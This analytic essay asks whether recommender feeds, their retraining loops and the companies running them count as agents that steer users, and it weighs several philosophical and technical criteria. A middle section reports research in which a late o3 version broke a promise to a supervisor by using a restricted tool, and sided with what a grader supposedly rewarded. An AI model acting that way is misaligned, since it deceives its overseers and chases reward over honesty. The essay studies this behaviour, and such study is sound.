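The ranking model in this example is myopic throughout, and the engineers see only that one group clicked more than the other. This is still steering, because if the weights had no effect on users' later behavior, they would lose the test and the company would drop them. The experiment loop plays the same role as population-based training in Krueger and colleagues' simulations, except that employees do the copying.

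A company can select for changes that make users more inclined to engage even if nobody proposes a change for that purpose. Suppose every proposed change moves the metric by +1 or −1 by making posts match users' existing tastes better or worse, and independently moves it by another +1 or −1 by changing the users themselves. The experiment measures only the total. If the company keeps only the changes that raise the metric, it keeps those that score +1 on both counts. All of these make users more inclined to engage, compared with half of the original proposals. Real effects are messier, but the bias runs in the same direction whenever a test lasts long enough for the changes in users to affect the metric.

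Narayanan explains in the essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that six months is too long for most experiments, and that a platform makes countless changes in that time, so it usually can't tell which of them made people quit. He testified in New Mexico that very short experiments were common practice at Meta. Such experiments are unlikely to pick out changes that slowly alter people's politics or tastes, but they could more easily pick out changes that affect moods or habits within days. Platforms have also automated some of this work with algorithms called contextual bandits, which run tests and adjust the system according to the results, so there may be no meeting at which someone could ask why a change worked.

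Longer experiments also have advantages for users. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement in the short term but lowered it over a year, so a short test would have favored a change that eventually put people off. But a test long enough to catch this kind of harm is also long enough to favor a change that makes users more dependent on the app. To tell whether a change helped users or made them dependent, the company has to find out why they stayed.

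Experiments compare two groups of users, so even a long experiment can't detect an effect that is the same in both. Suppose Facebook had tried the 30-to-1 reshare weight on 1 percent of its users. Publishers would have had little reason to change what they posted for such a small part of their audience. Once the weight applied to everyone, divisive posts would have reached more people, and publishers would have made more of them. If this happened after 2018, much of the extra outrage on Facebook came from an effect that employees neither intended nor selected through experiments.

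## The case that the training process is the agent

People at a platform choose what a feed's score counts, but they don't work out which posts will raise it. The training process does that by repeatedly adjusting a model or policy. Kenton and colleagues propose defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Under this definition, the training process can be an agent even when the policy it produces isn't.

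One of their borderline cases is a thermostat. Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat will keep switching the heater on whenever the room is cold, which makes the room colder still. It doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent. But if the designers had known about the heater, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat *together with* the process that created it does count. (Russell, who counted the thermostat by itself, only required it to sense and act.)

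Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. Once training ends, the policy stays the same even if its actions start to have different effects. Training again in the changed world would produce a different policy. So they count the training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy. They think simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them, though they admit that having to consider a system's origins may seem inconvenient.

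On this view, the skeptics are about half right. The software that picks which posts a user sees isn't an agent, but the training process that produced it is, even if no employee intended the result.

### Nodes for how things are determined

To make the definition testable, Kenton and colleagues add nodes to causal influence diagrams. An ordinary node stands for something that happens, such as which post the feed shows. Each ordinary node gets a *mechanism node* for the rule that determines it. The mechanism node for the post is the policy, and the one for the user's opinions is how those opinions respond to posts.

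Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so 25 percent of the time it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time, so a mouse that tries to go right finds it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If someone moves the cheese so that it is on the left 90 percent of the time, trying to go right succeeds only 30 percent of the time, and a mouse that knows this will go left. An arrow therefore runs from the mechanism for the cheese to the mechanism for the mouse's choice.

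The mouse would also change direction if the ice made it slip more often than not. But if finding cheese no longer depended on where the mouse ended up, it would stop adapting to the ice. The method uses this difference to separate what an agent is after (the cheese) from what it uses to get it (its position). The changes have to last long enough for the mouse to learn about them.

### Scoring a recommender on a model of its user

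Everitt and colleagues proposed a way for a recommender to maximize clicks without an incentive to change its users. The designers score it on the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user, rather than on real clicks. Changing the real user's opinions then doesn't affect the score. In the diagram, no path leads from the post through the user's later opinions to the score, so the recommender has no instrumental control incentive on those opinions.

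Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on how the designers got the model. The designers would usually train it on past clicks, which reflect how people reacted to past recommendations.

Suppose a system chooses ten posts at once. In the platform's records, people who saw ten boxing posts in a row clicked on the first one 10 percent of the time, but they gradually came to like boxing, and their click rate rose steadily to 30 percent by the tenth. A model trained on these records predicts 2 clicks from ten boxing posts. Cooking posts don't change people's tastes and get clicks 15 percent of the time, so the model predicts 1.5 clicks from ten. The system therefore picks boxing and creates another boxing fan. If boxing posts didn't change people's tastes either, their click rate would stay at 10 percent, the model would predict 1 click, and the system would pick cooking.

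The policy therefore depends on how people react to recommendations, even though nothing the present user does can affect the score. The mechanism nodes show this as a path:

how opinions respond to posts → how the score is calculated → the policy

The original diagram has no nodes for these rules, so it looks the same wherever the model came from. Kenton and colleagues conclude that researchers can trust this kind of incentive analysis only if no arrows lead into the mechanism of anything other than a decision. They say their example also casts doubt on other papers that rely on such diagrams, including those on user tampering and path-specific objectives.

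Everitt and colleagues had already noticed this problem. They wrote that the model must predict whether the *original* user, unaffected by earlier posts, would click, and suggested training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if shown on its own. In the boxing example, such a model would predict 10 percent for every boxing post, and the system would pick cooking. Kenton and colleagues accept that Everitt and colleagues probably had something like this in mind. So the two groups disagree less about which recommenders are safe than about whether the diagram can be used to distinguish safe recommenders from unsafe ones.

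It would be hard to build such a model for a real platform, because most users have already seen years of recommendations. A post offered individually can also still influence the user, for example through a headline that makes them angry enough to click. Feeds already rank posts by predicted engagement, using models trained on past users, so the proposal differs from ordinary practice mainly in its training data.

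### Adapting without steering

Kenton and colleagues take the path to mean that the recommender influences people in a goal-directed way. That seems right in the boxing example, because the system picks boxing for the extra clicks that come from creating a fan. But a policy can depend on how people react without steering them.

The earlier coin example shows this. Retraining settles on a prediction of 62.5 percent, but it would settle on 60 percent if predictions had no effect on users. So the model depends on how people react to it, but retraining doesn't exploit that reaction. If it did, it would move to 66.7 percent, where the influence on users makes the error smallest.

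Elsewhere in the paper, Kenton and colleagues say that only a system that adapts can be said to be trying to influence something. This makes adaptation necessary, but the coin example shows it isn't sufficient.

The test works better on the earlier example, in which a higher prediction makes the outcome less variable. Ordinary retraining predicts 0 whether or not predictions have this effect. Copying the best-performing models favors predictions near 0.5, but would favor 0 without the effect. Of the two, only the copying process adapts to its own influence on the outcome.

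### Where to draw the boundary

If a thermostat counts as an agent when we include its designers, then so does a hammer when we include its toolmaker, because the toolmaker would have made a lighter one for softer nails. This might suggest that, under this definition, whether something is an agent depends only on where someone chose to draw the system's boundary.

That is partly true. Kenton and colleagues say that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the modeler includes, and that choosing coarser or finer variables may affect whether the method finds an agent at all. By contrast, Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, judge a machine by its internal workings and ignore how it was made, so a frozen policy could be an agent under their approach.

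Still, once we fix the boundary, the answer depends on the facts. In the earlier example with two posts, myopic training produces a policy that shows post A, whether or not post B raises tomorrow's clicks. Training with γ = 0.9 produces a policy that shows B, but only if B has that effect. Both training processes are agents by Kenton and colleagues' definition, since either would produce a different policy if today's click rates were different enough, but only the long-horizon process steers users. Skeptics can therefore accept that training is an agent without accepting that feeds steer anyone.

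The boundary also matters when a system has several parts. In actor-critic methods, one component (the critic) predicts the reward for each action, and another (the actor) chooses the action the critic rates highest. Kenton and colleagues' method classifies both as agents, because the critic's goal is to predict accurately and the actor's is to act on the critic's predictions. A feed is divided similarly, with the ranking model as the critic and the sort as the actor.

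Kenton and colleagues credit a researcher named Christiano with pointing out that if the diagram treats only the critic as an agent, the analysis finds no incentive to influence the world. The system as a whole clearly has one, and it appears when the diagram treats the two components as a single agent. This weakens the skeptics' argument that the ranking model only predicts and the sort only sorts. Even if both statements are true, the combination can select posts for their effect on the user's mood when that mood affects clicks. It still has no incentive to change the user's future tastes unless the ranking model's predictions take future clicks into account.

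The most useful boundary depends on what one wants to predict. The frozen policy is enough to predict what a user will see tonight. But predicting what the feed will show a month after the platform demotes extreme posts also requires including the retraining loop, because retraining may lead the policy to promote other posts with the same effect.

### Systems that keep learning

The contrast between a training process and a frozen policy assumes that training stops. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) criticizes the field for treating learning as finding a solution to a task rather than as adaptation. Facebook, for example, retrained its notification model every day on data from the people it was notifying, so the system those people dealt with included the training process. If notifications had started to drive people away, later versions of the model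 would have sent fewer, as far as the score and the volume controller allowed.

On a platform like this, Kenton and colleagues' conclusion about the frozen policy still holds for any one day, but not for the system over several weeks. Retraining doesn't necessarily add steering, though. If the platform retrains a myopic ranking model every hour, the model will keep up with what people click on now, but training still won't reward it for what they click on next month.

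A policy that adapts without any training is harder to classify. Many rankers take a user's recent history as input, so someone who skips three political videos may see a cooking video next. We can say that the policy hasn't changed, because its rule always included "after three skips, show cooking", or we can treat this user's tastes as part of the world, in which case the system has adapted to them. Kasirzadeh and Evans' simulated feed adapted in a more elaborate way. It first identified which side a user was on and then polarized them with posts from the opposing side.

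That policy adapts to the user's politics, but it probably wouldn't adapt to a change in how posts affect people. If posts from the opposing side stopped polarizing anyone, the system would probably keep showing them and lose clicks. Such posts always polarized the partisan users it trained on, so training gave it no incentive to learn to check whether they still did.

If only half of the partisan users in training could be polarized, training would favor a policy that shows a user a few opposing posts, checks whether the user has started clicking more on their own side's posts, and stops if not. In the simulation, about four opposing posts could raise the chance of a click from 0.40 to 0.75, a difference that would usually show within about ten more posts. This frozen policy would pass Kenton and colleagues' test without retraining. They say only that frozen policies *in general* aren't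 agents, so this one could be an exception. The live tests described earlier didn't look for policies of this kind.

### Turner's argument about reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that a trained policy usually doesn't end up pursuing what its training process optimizes for. He thinks of reward as something that changes the policy rather than as the policy's goal.

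In one of Turner's examples, a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a trash can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. The robot doesn't need to know about the button for this to happen. If it later finds out what the button does, it still has no particular reason to press it, because training has only strengthened its tendency to put trash away. Turner calls a system a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward.

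One objection is that training selects policies for getting a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in a maze, selecting for reaching the goal also selects for reaching red things. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but that isn't what most people are trying to do.

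Another objection is that some reinforcement learning algorithms provably find the policy with the highest reward. Turner answers that if such theorems applied to people, a sufficiently rewarding drug on the other side of the world would force everyone to travel there and take it. They don't apply because real learners can't try everything, and an AI that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself. I find this reply less convincing for feeds. A platform loses only a click or two by showing someone a bad post, so it can try almost every kind of post.

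In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to methods such as REINFORCE that adjust a policy directly. That includes YouTube's REINFORCE recommender but not SlateQ or Facebook's notification system, because those two estimate the future reward from each option and choose according to the estimates. Such a policy does represent future reward, at least in the sense that it contains a number that stands for it.

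Even so, a frozen policy of this kind wouldn't pursue reward wherever it appeared. Suppose a bug makes X record a like every time a certain kind of video appears in someone's feed. A frozen policy would rank those videos much as before, apart from reacting to the false likes in each user's history. The false likes produce a new ranking only once X retrains the model on the new records. The retrained model predicts a like for these videos with a probability close to 1. At X's weight of 0.5 per like, that adds almost 0.5 to their scores, compared with a total of 0.07 for the provocative question in the earlier example, so the videos go to the top of the feed even though nobody likes them.

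Turner's argument therefore supports the view that the optimizing happens in training, but it doesn't count against steering. A policy may show polarizing posts because showing them during training led to more clicks later, even if nothing inside the policy represents later clicks.

### Language models that act on what the grader rewards

Some language models seem to learn to act on their beliefs about reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy's documents said that the automated grader that scores the model's answers prefers one style of code and that users prefer another. The other copy's documents said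 the opposite. The researchers then had both copies write code and measured how strongly each favored the style its grader supposedly preferred.

The tendency to side with the grader generally grew during training. The results changed much less when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

Another test asked a model to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then gave it a task it couldn't complete without the tool. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that a late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time if the documents said the grader rewards completing the task, and 9 percent if they said it rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The late version had broken its promise about 87 percent of the time before it saw any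 documents, so the documents mainly changed its behavior when they said honesty was rewarded.

This resembles Kenton and colleagues' test. They classify humans as agents because humans usually change their behavior when they learn that their actions have different consequences. The late version of o3 did much the same. Its policy wasn't strictly frozen, since training on the documents changed the model's weights, but that training didn't reward it for keeping or breaking promises.

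The results count against a broad reading of Turner, that trained models don't care about reward at all. They don't quite meet Turner's own criterion, because the late version broke its promise *in order to* complete the task. In an example that comes closer, a user asked a late version for a random odd number. A stray block of text indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. However, the researchers chose that example because it was striking, so it doesn't show how common such behavior is. Turner had also said that the essay didn't analyze models that start out as pretrained language models, which are trained on text about reward before they receive any.

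In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but didn't find it.

### Do these results apply to rankers?

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues ask why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. They introduce a mathematical framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, to measure the training pressures responsible. In a toy model from *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still take over if the training is diverse enough.

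This is a reason to expect less reward-seeking in rankers than in language models. A language model in training may face thousands of tasks with different graders, so working out what each grader rewards is a useful general skill. A ranking model predicts the same few things every day. It doesn't receive the weights that turn its predictions into a score, so X can raise the weight on replies without changing any of the predictions. A model trained only on clicks and viewing histories has also had no training on text about graders, so it couldn't interpret Højmark and colleagues' documents.

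Other results about how traits spread should carry over more easily, because they don't require a model to have beliefs. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) includes an experiment on a policy so small that the researchers could calculate everything exactly. A trait could become more common when it was correlated with reward, even though the reward function didn't mention it. They tracked this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, it is

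change in average trait = covariance of trait and success / average success

Suppose half of the posts a feed shows are polarizing, and that these earn an average reward of 0.12, compared with 0.10 for the rest. The average reward is then 0.11, and the covariance between being polarizing and reward is 0.005. If training multiplies each kind's share by its reward divided by the average, the polarizing share rises by 0.005/0.11, or about 4.5 percentage points, to 54.5 percent. This can happen without anything in the training representing polarization.

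The calculation is the same whether polarizing posts get more engagement because people already like them (reallyeli's by-product explanation) or because the posts change people in ways that increase engagement later (steering). So a measurement showing that training favors polarizing posts wouldn't by itself settle the dispute.

The experiment also showed that a trait can't spread unless some action displays it. A feed can only select for kinds of posts that someone has already written, whereas a language model can write something new.

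A recommender built on a pretrained language model would be a closer match. Its pretraining text would include discussion of engagement, and probably of why platforms want it. The training would also be more varied if a platform used reinforcement learning to train it on several products, each with its own score. Researchers could adapt Højmark and colleagues' method by telling one copy that the platform rewards watch time and another that it rewards saved posts. They could then compare the two copies' feeds.

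## What each criterion of agency says about the same feed

This section applies each definition of agency to the same ordinary feed. The feed's ranking model predicts how a user will respond right now to each candidate post, and the software shows the posts with the highest weighted sums of these predictions. The platform retrains the model every day. Engineers test changes to the weights and the app on random groups of users for 60 days and keep the changes that raise total engagement. In the earlier example, this feed shows post A, which has a 0.30 chance of a click today, instead of post B, which has a 0.20 chance today but would raise tomorrow's chance to 0.50.

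At least three things behind the feed might be agents: the frozen policy, the retraining loop, and the company, including its experiments. Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. This definition usually excludes the frozen policy and includes the process that trained it. Other definitions depend on what people built a system to do, how it behaves, or what happens inside it.

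### Design intent

By the criterion of design intent, something is an agent if its makers built it to choose actions in pursuit of a goal, and a tool if they built it to produce something for others to use. The ranking model is therefore a tool. The policy picks posts by itself, but only by following the engineers' rule to sort them by score. The engineers built the retraining loop to keep the predictions up to date. The company is the clear case of an agent, because people set up companies to pursue goals.

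The name engineers give a system is poor evidence of what it is. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) notes that technical papers often use the word for systems that may not meet any deeper criterion. It draws on a 1995 paper by Wooldridge and Jennings, who distinguished a weak notion of agency from a stronger one. Under the weak notion, an agent works autonomously, interacts with other agents, responds promptly to its surroundings, and takes the initiative. The stronger notion adds human-like properties such as belief, intention and obligation.

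The fixed feed is autonomous and responsive, but it does nothing until someone opens the app. A system that decides when to send notifications takes the initiative, so Facebook's notifications come closer to meeting the weak notion of agency than its feed does.

Design intent matters for deciding who is responsible for a feed, but it doesn't reliably tell us how the feed will behave. In Krueger and colleagues' simulations, some learners built only to predict numbers made their own targets easier to predict.

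### Behavior

The philosopher Daniel Dennett asks which way of explaining a system works best. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) contrasts two of his strategies. In the physical stance, we predict what a system will do from the laws of physics and what the system is made of. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent that acts on beliefs and desires. As Biehl and Virgo summarize Dennett's approach, we should interpret something as an agent if the intentional stance improves our predictions.

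Dennett also described a design stance, which predicts a system's behavior from what it was designed to do. Both papers set it aside, but for a feed it is the obvious alternative to the intentional stance. An engineer who knows the weights can predict the order of the posts by adding up the scores, while a user who doesn't know them will do better by assuming that the feed thinks they like boxing and wants them to click. So the frozen policy may count as an agent for the user but not for the engineer.

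The intentional stance is more informative when we ask which desire best predicts what the feed shows. "It wants me to click now" predicts post A, while "it wants to turn me into someone who clicks more" predicts post B. The fixed feed shows A, so even someone who calls it an agent should attribute the first desire to it. People can therefore agree that a feed is an agent in Dennett's sense and still deny that it steers anyone's tastes.

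The intentional stance works badly for the retraining loop. In the earlier example where a higher prediction makes the outcome less variable, an agent that wanted a small error would predict 0.5, but retraining moves the prediction to 0. We could keep the intentional explanation by adding a false belief that predictions don't affect outcomes, but "it fits the latest data" is simpler and just as accurate. The stance works well for the company, as it did for Facebook's decision to weaken its model for suppressing objectionable posts.

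#### The compression test

Orseau and colleagues turn Dennett's idea into a calculation. They describe a *device* directly, by what it does in response to each input. They describe an *agent* by the goal it maximizes, with some allowance for mistakes. Each kind of description gives the observed behavior a probability, which averages over all the devices or goals under consideration. If M_d is the average for devices and M_g is the average for agents, and the two start out equally likely, then

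P(agent | behavior) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

The test favors descriptions that account for the behavior with fewer details, because they can get a higher starting weight and spread their predictions over fewer possible outcomes.

The experiments used a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds strongly favored the device description. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favored the agent description by more than 900 to 1. They also favored the agent description when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon it could have reached in 36, because few devices would have got there at all. When the triangle followed the walls, a simple rule about turning at walls explained its path much better than any of the four goals did, even though the movement looked purposeful.

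For a feed, the result depends on which devices we allow. Suppose a feed chooses among four kinds of post, twice for each of ten kinds of user, and always picks the kind of post that the user is most likely to click on. A device like those in the grid world would be a table with a separate entry for each kind of user. Such a table gives the first choice for each kind of user a probability of 1/4 and the matching second choice 2/5, so the pair has a probability of 1/10. The probability of all 20 choices is then one in 10 billion.

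Suppose the agent description allows four goals, one of which is to get a click now. With an unknown error rate, that goal gives the 20 choices a probability of 1/21, or 1/84 after we divide the starting weight among the four goals. The test then favors "agent" over a device described by a table by more than 100 million to one. But nobody who knows how feeds work would describe one with a table. If the possible devices include the rule "sort by the chance of a click", that rule predicts the choices as well as the goal does, and the result is roughly a tie when the starting weights are similar.

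Orseau and colleagues say something similar about thermostats, which are borderline cases because "heat when it's cold" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple. They contrast thermostats with the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which can choose strong moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network is mostly a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short. A ranking model is also a huge list of numbers, but the rules of Go are short, and together with the goal they determine which moves are good. To predict posts from "it wants clicks", we need to add a great deal of information about users, and with that information the sorting rule is just as short a description.

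#### Optimizing systems

*The ground of optimization*, a 2020 essay by Alex Flint, defines an *optimizing system* by where it ends up rather than by its goals. Such a system tends to move toward a small set of target states from a much larger set of starting states, and keeps doing so when disturbed along the way. One example is a program that finds the square root of two by improving a guess. The program still arrives at the same answer if someone overwrites the guess while it is running. A neural network that identifies faces in a single pass is not an optimizing system, because it computes an output and stops.

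By itself, the frozen policy resembles the face identifier. But the essay's method applies to the whole system, which here includes the user. After Yu and colleagues' browser extension stopped adding news videos to people's YouTube histories, the system didn't return to its earlier state, at least in the weeks studied. In Jiang and colleagues' simulations, users' interests narrowed, but which items they narrowed to could depend on where each user began. Neither case looks much like movement toward a small set of targets.

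The retraining loop can qualify as an agent. In Hardt's example, a video's predicted watch time settles at the same value whatever its starting value. The loop's target is a prediction that fits the data, not more clicks. If someone set the predictions to those that would make users easiest to predict, retraining would move them away from that point.

The company resembles another of Flint's examples, a team building a house. If someone removes a wall overnight, the builders put it back. Similarly, if a bug reduced engagement, engineers would look for the cause and fix it. Flint also considers how easily a small change can give a system a new target. A company scores highly on this too. YouTube, for example, switched its target from clicks to watch time. But an optimizing system isn't necessarily an agent, since Flint also counts a growing tree and a ball rolling into a valley as optimizing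 systems.

### What happens inside

#### Planning and models of consequences

A planner compares possible actions by predicting the outcome of each. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) holds that a version of this ability, making counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions, is the essential property of agency.

The fixed feed has a little of this ability. For each candidate post, the ranking model predicts what the user would do after seeing it, even though the user will never see most of these posts. But it predicts only the immediate response. Nothing in the model represents what the user will be like tomorrow, so the policy can't rank a post higher for its effect on the user's future. The retraining loop fits the model to past data without comparing possible futures, though employees do compare them, for example when they draw arrows from fewer notifications to less time spent.

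Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that a system must have learned an approximate model of what causes what if it keeps making nearly the best possible decisions after a wide range of changes to its environment. The model becomes exact as the decisions become optimal. The proof reconstructs the causal model from the way the system's decisions change. A ranking model that performed this well under such changes would therefore have learned more about causes than its designers put in.

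Predicting clicks is the kind of task the theorem covers. If a ranking model stayed accurate when people changed their habits, the app was redesigned and a new type of video appeared, it would have to contain a fair amount of information about why people click. But the feed gets new data every day and can keep up with such changes by relearning, so its accuracy over the months is weak evidence that any one version contains this information.

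Richens and Everitt's theorem also rests on the assumption that a decision doesn't affect its own payoff by changing the environment. A post can change a user's tastes and thereby their later clicks, which violates that assumption and is the effect that matters most here. So the theorem gives no reason to think that a feed has learned a model of its own effects on people.

#### Learning from reward

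In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory that agents learn to respond selectively to features of their environment. Butlin thinks this theory counts too many things as agents. The image classifier AlexNet, for example, learned to label pictures of pandas "panda", but it doesn't pursue anything.

Butlin therefore adds a requirement. An entity is an agent if and only if it responds selectively to its inputs because of a process that includes learning *and* is sensitive to instrumental value. To be sensitive in this way, the process must respond to information about how outputs change later inputs. It must also work to increase some kind of feedback over a series of interactions, not just one response at a time.

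By this definition, the fixed ranking model isn't an agent. It learns the correct output for each input, as AlexNet did. Its recommendations affect the data it gets tomorrow, but its training doesn't use that connection. Adding a simple bandit algorithm, which tries several posts and settles on the one with the highest click rate, generally wouldn't make the system an agent. Butlin excludes such algorithms because they don't exploit the effects of their choices on later situations.

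The weights are harder to classify. Butlin accepts Monte Carlo control, a method that tries out choices, records the total reward that follows each one, and favors those with higher averages. It doesn't record how a choice led to later reward. A 60-day experiment comparing two versions of the feed works similarly. If the new weights won because they made users more combative, then a process sensitive to later consequences chose part of the frozen policy. Butlin doesn't discuss such a case. The model doesn't seem to be an agent by this criterion, but the policy as a whole seems borderline if experiments like this shaped it.

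#### Consistent beliefs and goals

Biehl and Virgo ask whether we can consistently interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs. After each input, the machine's next state must represent the belief that Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, would give. The machine must also choose the best action for some goal, given those beliefs. The beliefs can be false, as long as the machine updates them correctly.

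Suppose a new user has a 50 percent chance of being a boxing fan, based on the feed's record of them. Fans click on 30 percent of boxing posts and other people click on 10 percent, so the predicted click rate for boxing is 20 percent. The feed shows cooking, which has a rate of 22 percent. Then the user clicks on a boxing post that a friend sent. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the user is a fan rises to 75 percent, and the predicted click rate for boxing rises to 25 percent. If the feed's new internal state gives this prediction and the feed switches to boxing, its behavior fits the interpretation so far.

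An ideal version of the fixed feed would meet Biehl and Virgo's definition, with immediate engagement as its goal. The actual feed would not, because the definition requires exact updating by Bayes' rule and a neural network only approximates it. Biehl and Virgo acknowledge this limit and present the definition as one example of what a formal account could look like.

The test is also too easy to pass if we can choose any goal we like. For a machine without randomness, we can interpret each internal state as certainty about some hidden state of the world, then invent a goal that rewards exactly the output the machine gives. Karnofsky made much the same point about fitting a utility function to Google Maps. So we should ask whether a feed fits a goal that we chose in advance.

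### The verdicts

| Criterion | Frozen policy | Retraining loop | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design intent | No: engineers built it to predict and sort | No: engineers built it to keep predictions current | Yes: people set it up to pursue goals |
| Intentional stance | Yes for a user without the code, with the goal of a click now | No: "fits the latest data" predicts it better | Yes: its goals predict its choices |
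| Compression test | Tie: the rule and the goal are equally short | No: a short rule describes it | Probably: no short rule covers its behavior |
| Optimizing system | Probably not: the evidence shows no small set of targets | Yes, toward predictions that fit, if its influence on users is weak enough | Yes, toward high metrics |
| Planning | Barely: it looks one response ahead | No: it compares no futures | Yes: employees compare plans |
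| Learning from reward | No for the model; borderline for weights chosen by long experiments | No: it ignores how posts change later data | Yes: it keeps changes for their later results |
| Consistent beliefs and goals | Only approximately, with the goal of engagement now | No: its updates don't follow Bayes' rule exactly | Unknown: nobody can list its internal states |

The company counts as an agent by every criterion except the one in the last row, where nobody can run the test. This is expected, both because the company contains people and because of List's argument about group agency. The retraining loop does worst, even though public discussion of "the algorithm" often focuses on systems that keep learning.

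### Replacing the ranker with a long-horizon one

Now suppose the platform replaces its ranking model with one like SlateQ, which predicts total future engagement, and sets the discount factor γ at 0.9. The rest of the feed stays the same. The feed now shows post B.

The company's verdicts all stay the same. The clearest change is in the row for learning from reward, where the frozen policy goes from "no" to "yes". Training now credits a post with the engagement that follows it, so the policy shows B because of what B leads to. Freezing the policy doesn't change this verdict, because Butlin defines actions by the history that produced them. The retraining loop also becomes sensitive to instrumental value, since it now learns from what happens after each post.

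Judged by design intent, the feed is now somewhat closer to being an agent. Engineers still built a predictor and a sort, but they built them to increase later engagement. The verdict under the intentional stance is the same as before, but the desire attributed to the feed changes, because "it wants me to click more over the coming days" now predicts the feed better than "it wants me to click now".

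The compression test now gives more support to "agent". To predict the choice of B from facts about users, a device description must include a calculation over future visits, whereas an agent description only needs the goal. This comparison is slightly unfair because the test ignores the computation needed to get from the goal to the best plan. Orseau and colleagues note this problem in one version of their test and suggest compensating by lowering the starting weight of agents. Someone who could see the model's long-run predictions could also predict the choice with a short rule again, by sorting on those predictions.

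The answer to whether the feed is an optimizing system might also change. In Kasirzadeh and Evans' simulation, the learned policy pushed left-wing users with different starting points toward the same maximum chance of clicking on left-wing posts. To meet the definition, the policy would also have to push users back if something made them more moderate halfway through, which the simulation didn't test.

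SlateQ does little planning. It gives each video a single number for future engagement, but doesn't predict what the user will do at any particular time. Matveev and colleagues' music recommender plans more, because it can simulate a user's responses before it picks a track.

These changes in behavior depend on posts like B existing. If no post affected later engagement, the long-horizon ranker would show the same posts as the myopic one, and no behavioral test could distinguish them. Butlin's criterion might still separate them, because only the long-horizon ranker learned from later rewards.

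### Shah's objection

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that work on recommenders would teach us much about controlling more advanced AI. In Shah's view, the main concern with advanced AI is that it acts deliberately and makes new plans in situations it hasn't met before, which recommender systems don't do.

Shah is right about the fixed feed, which plans no further than one response. The long-horizon version doesn't deliberate either, and most such systems just look up a number for each post. Matveev and colleagues' recommender does plan, but only within a run of recommended tracks.

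The best reply is that a system doesn't need to deliberate to choose something for its later effects. Butlin explains this with DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games and does little reasoning when it picks a move. Methods of this type adjust their estimate of an action's value by a fraction of

reward now + γ × (estimated value of the best next action) − current estimate

Suppose a feed's estimate for post B is 0.20, the post's chance of a click today. If the best post tomorrow has an estimated value of 0.50, the average correction is 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.45, so the estimate rises toward 0.65. The estimate for post A rises toward only 0.57. The feed eventually shows B without ever planning to change the user. In the same way, repeated corrections can give early posts in a long series credit for later clicks.

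Butlin also denies that planning is enough for agency. A program can plan the best route using a map its programmer gave it, without having learned anything. An account of agency based only on reasoning in the moment has trouble explaining the difference between AlexNet and DQN, since neither does much of that reasoning.

This reply addresses the suggestion that feeds can't steer because they don't plan, but not Shah's point about new situations. A policy that learned to show B because doing so raised reward in training may keep showing it even when that stops working, whereas a capable planner could notice the change and try something else. Retraining partly corrects this, but only after new data come in. This difference between today's feeds and the systems Shah has in mind matters to someone worried about an AI that finds its own way around a safety measure.

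### Does manipulation require intention?

People who call feeds manipulative sometimes assume they first have to show that a feed is an agent with intentions. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) analyze manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They say a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects some objective. They add that attributing intent in this sense isn't a claim about minds or moral status and doesn't excuse the designers.

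The paper doesn't settle on a definition of manipulation, because both including intent and leaving it out cause problems. If we include it, we have to measure it, and researchers don't agree on how. If we leave it out, we may count accidents. For example, a feed trying out posts at random might show someone a post that influences them covertly and harmfully and also raises the feed's score. It would be odd to call this manipulation if the feed didn't do it consistently.

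One proposal, by Ashton, is specific enough to apply to the fixed feed. It says a system intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. When a user clicks on a post, the feed could have shown a different one, it records the click, it had predicted the click, and the click counts toward its score. In this thin sense, the feed intends the click. It doesn't intend any change in the user's tastes, because it doesn't foresee one and gains nothing from it. The long-horizon feed does gain from such a change, but it foresees only the extra engagement, not the change that produces it.

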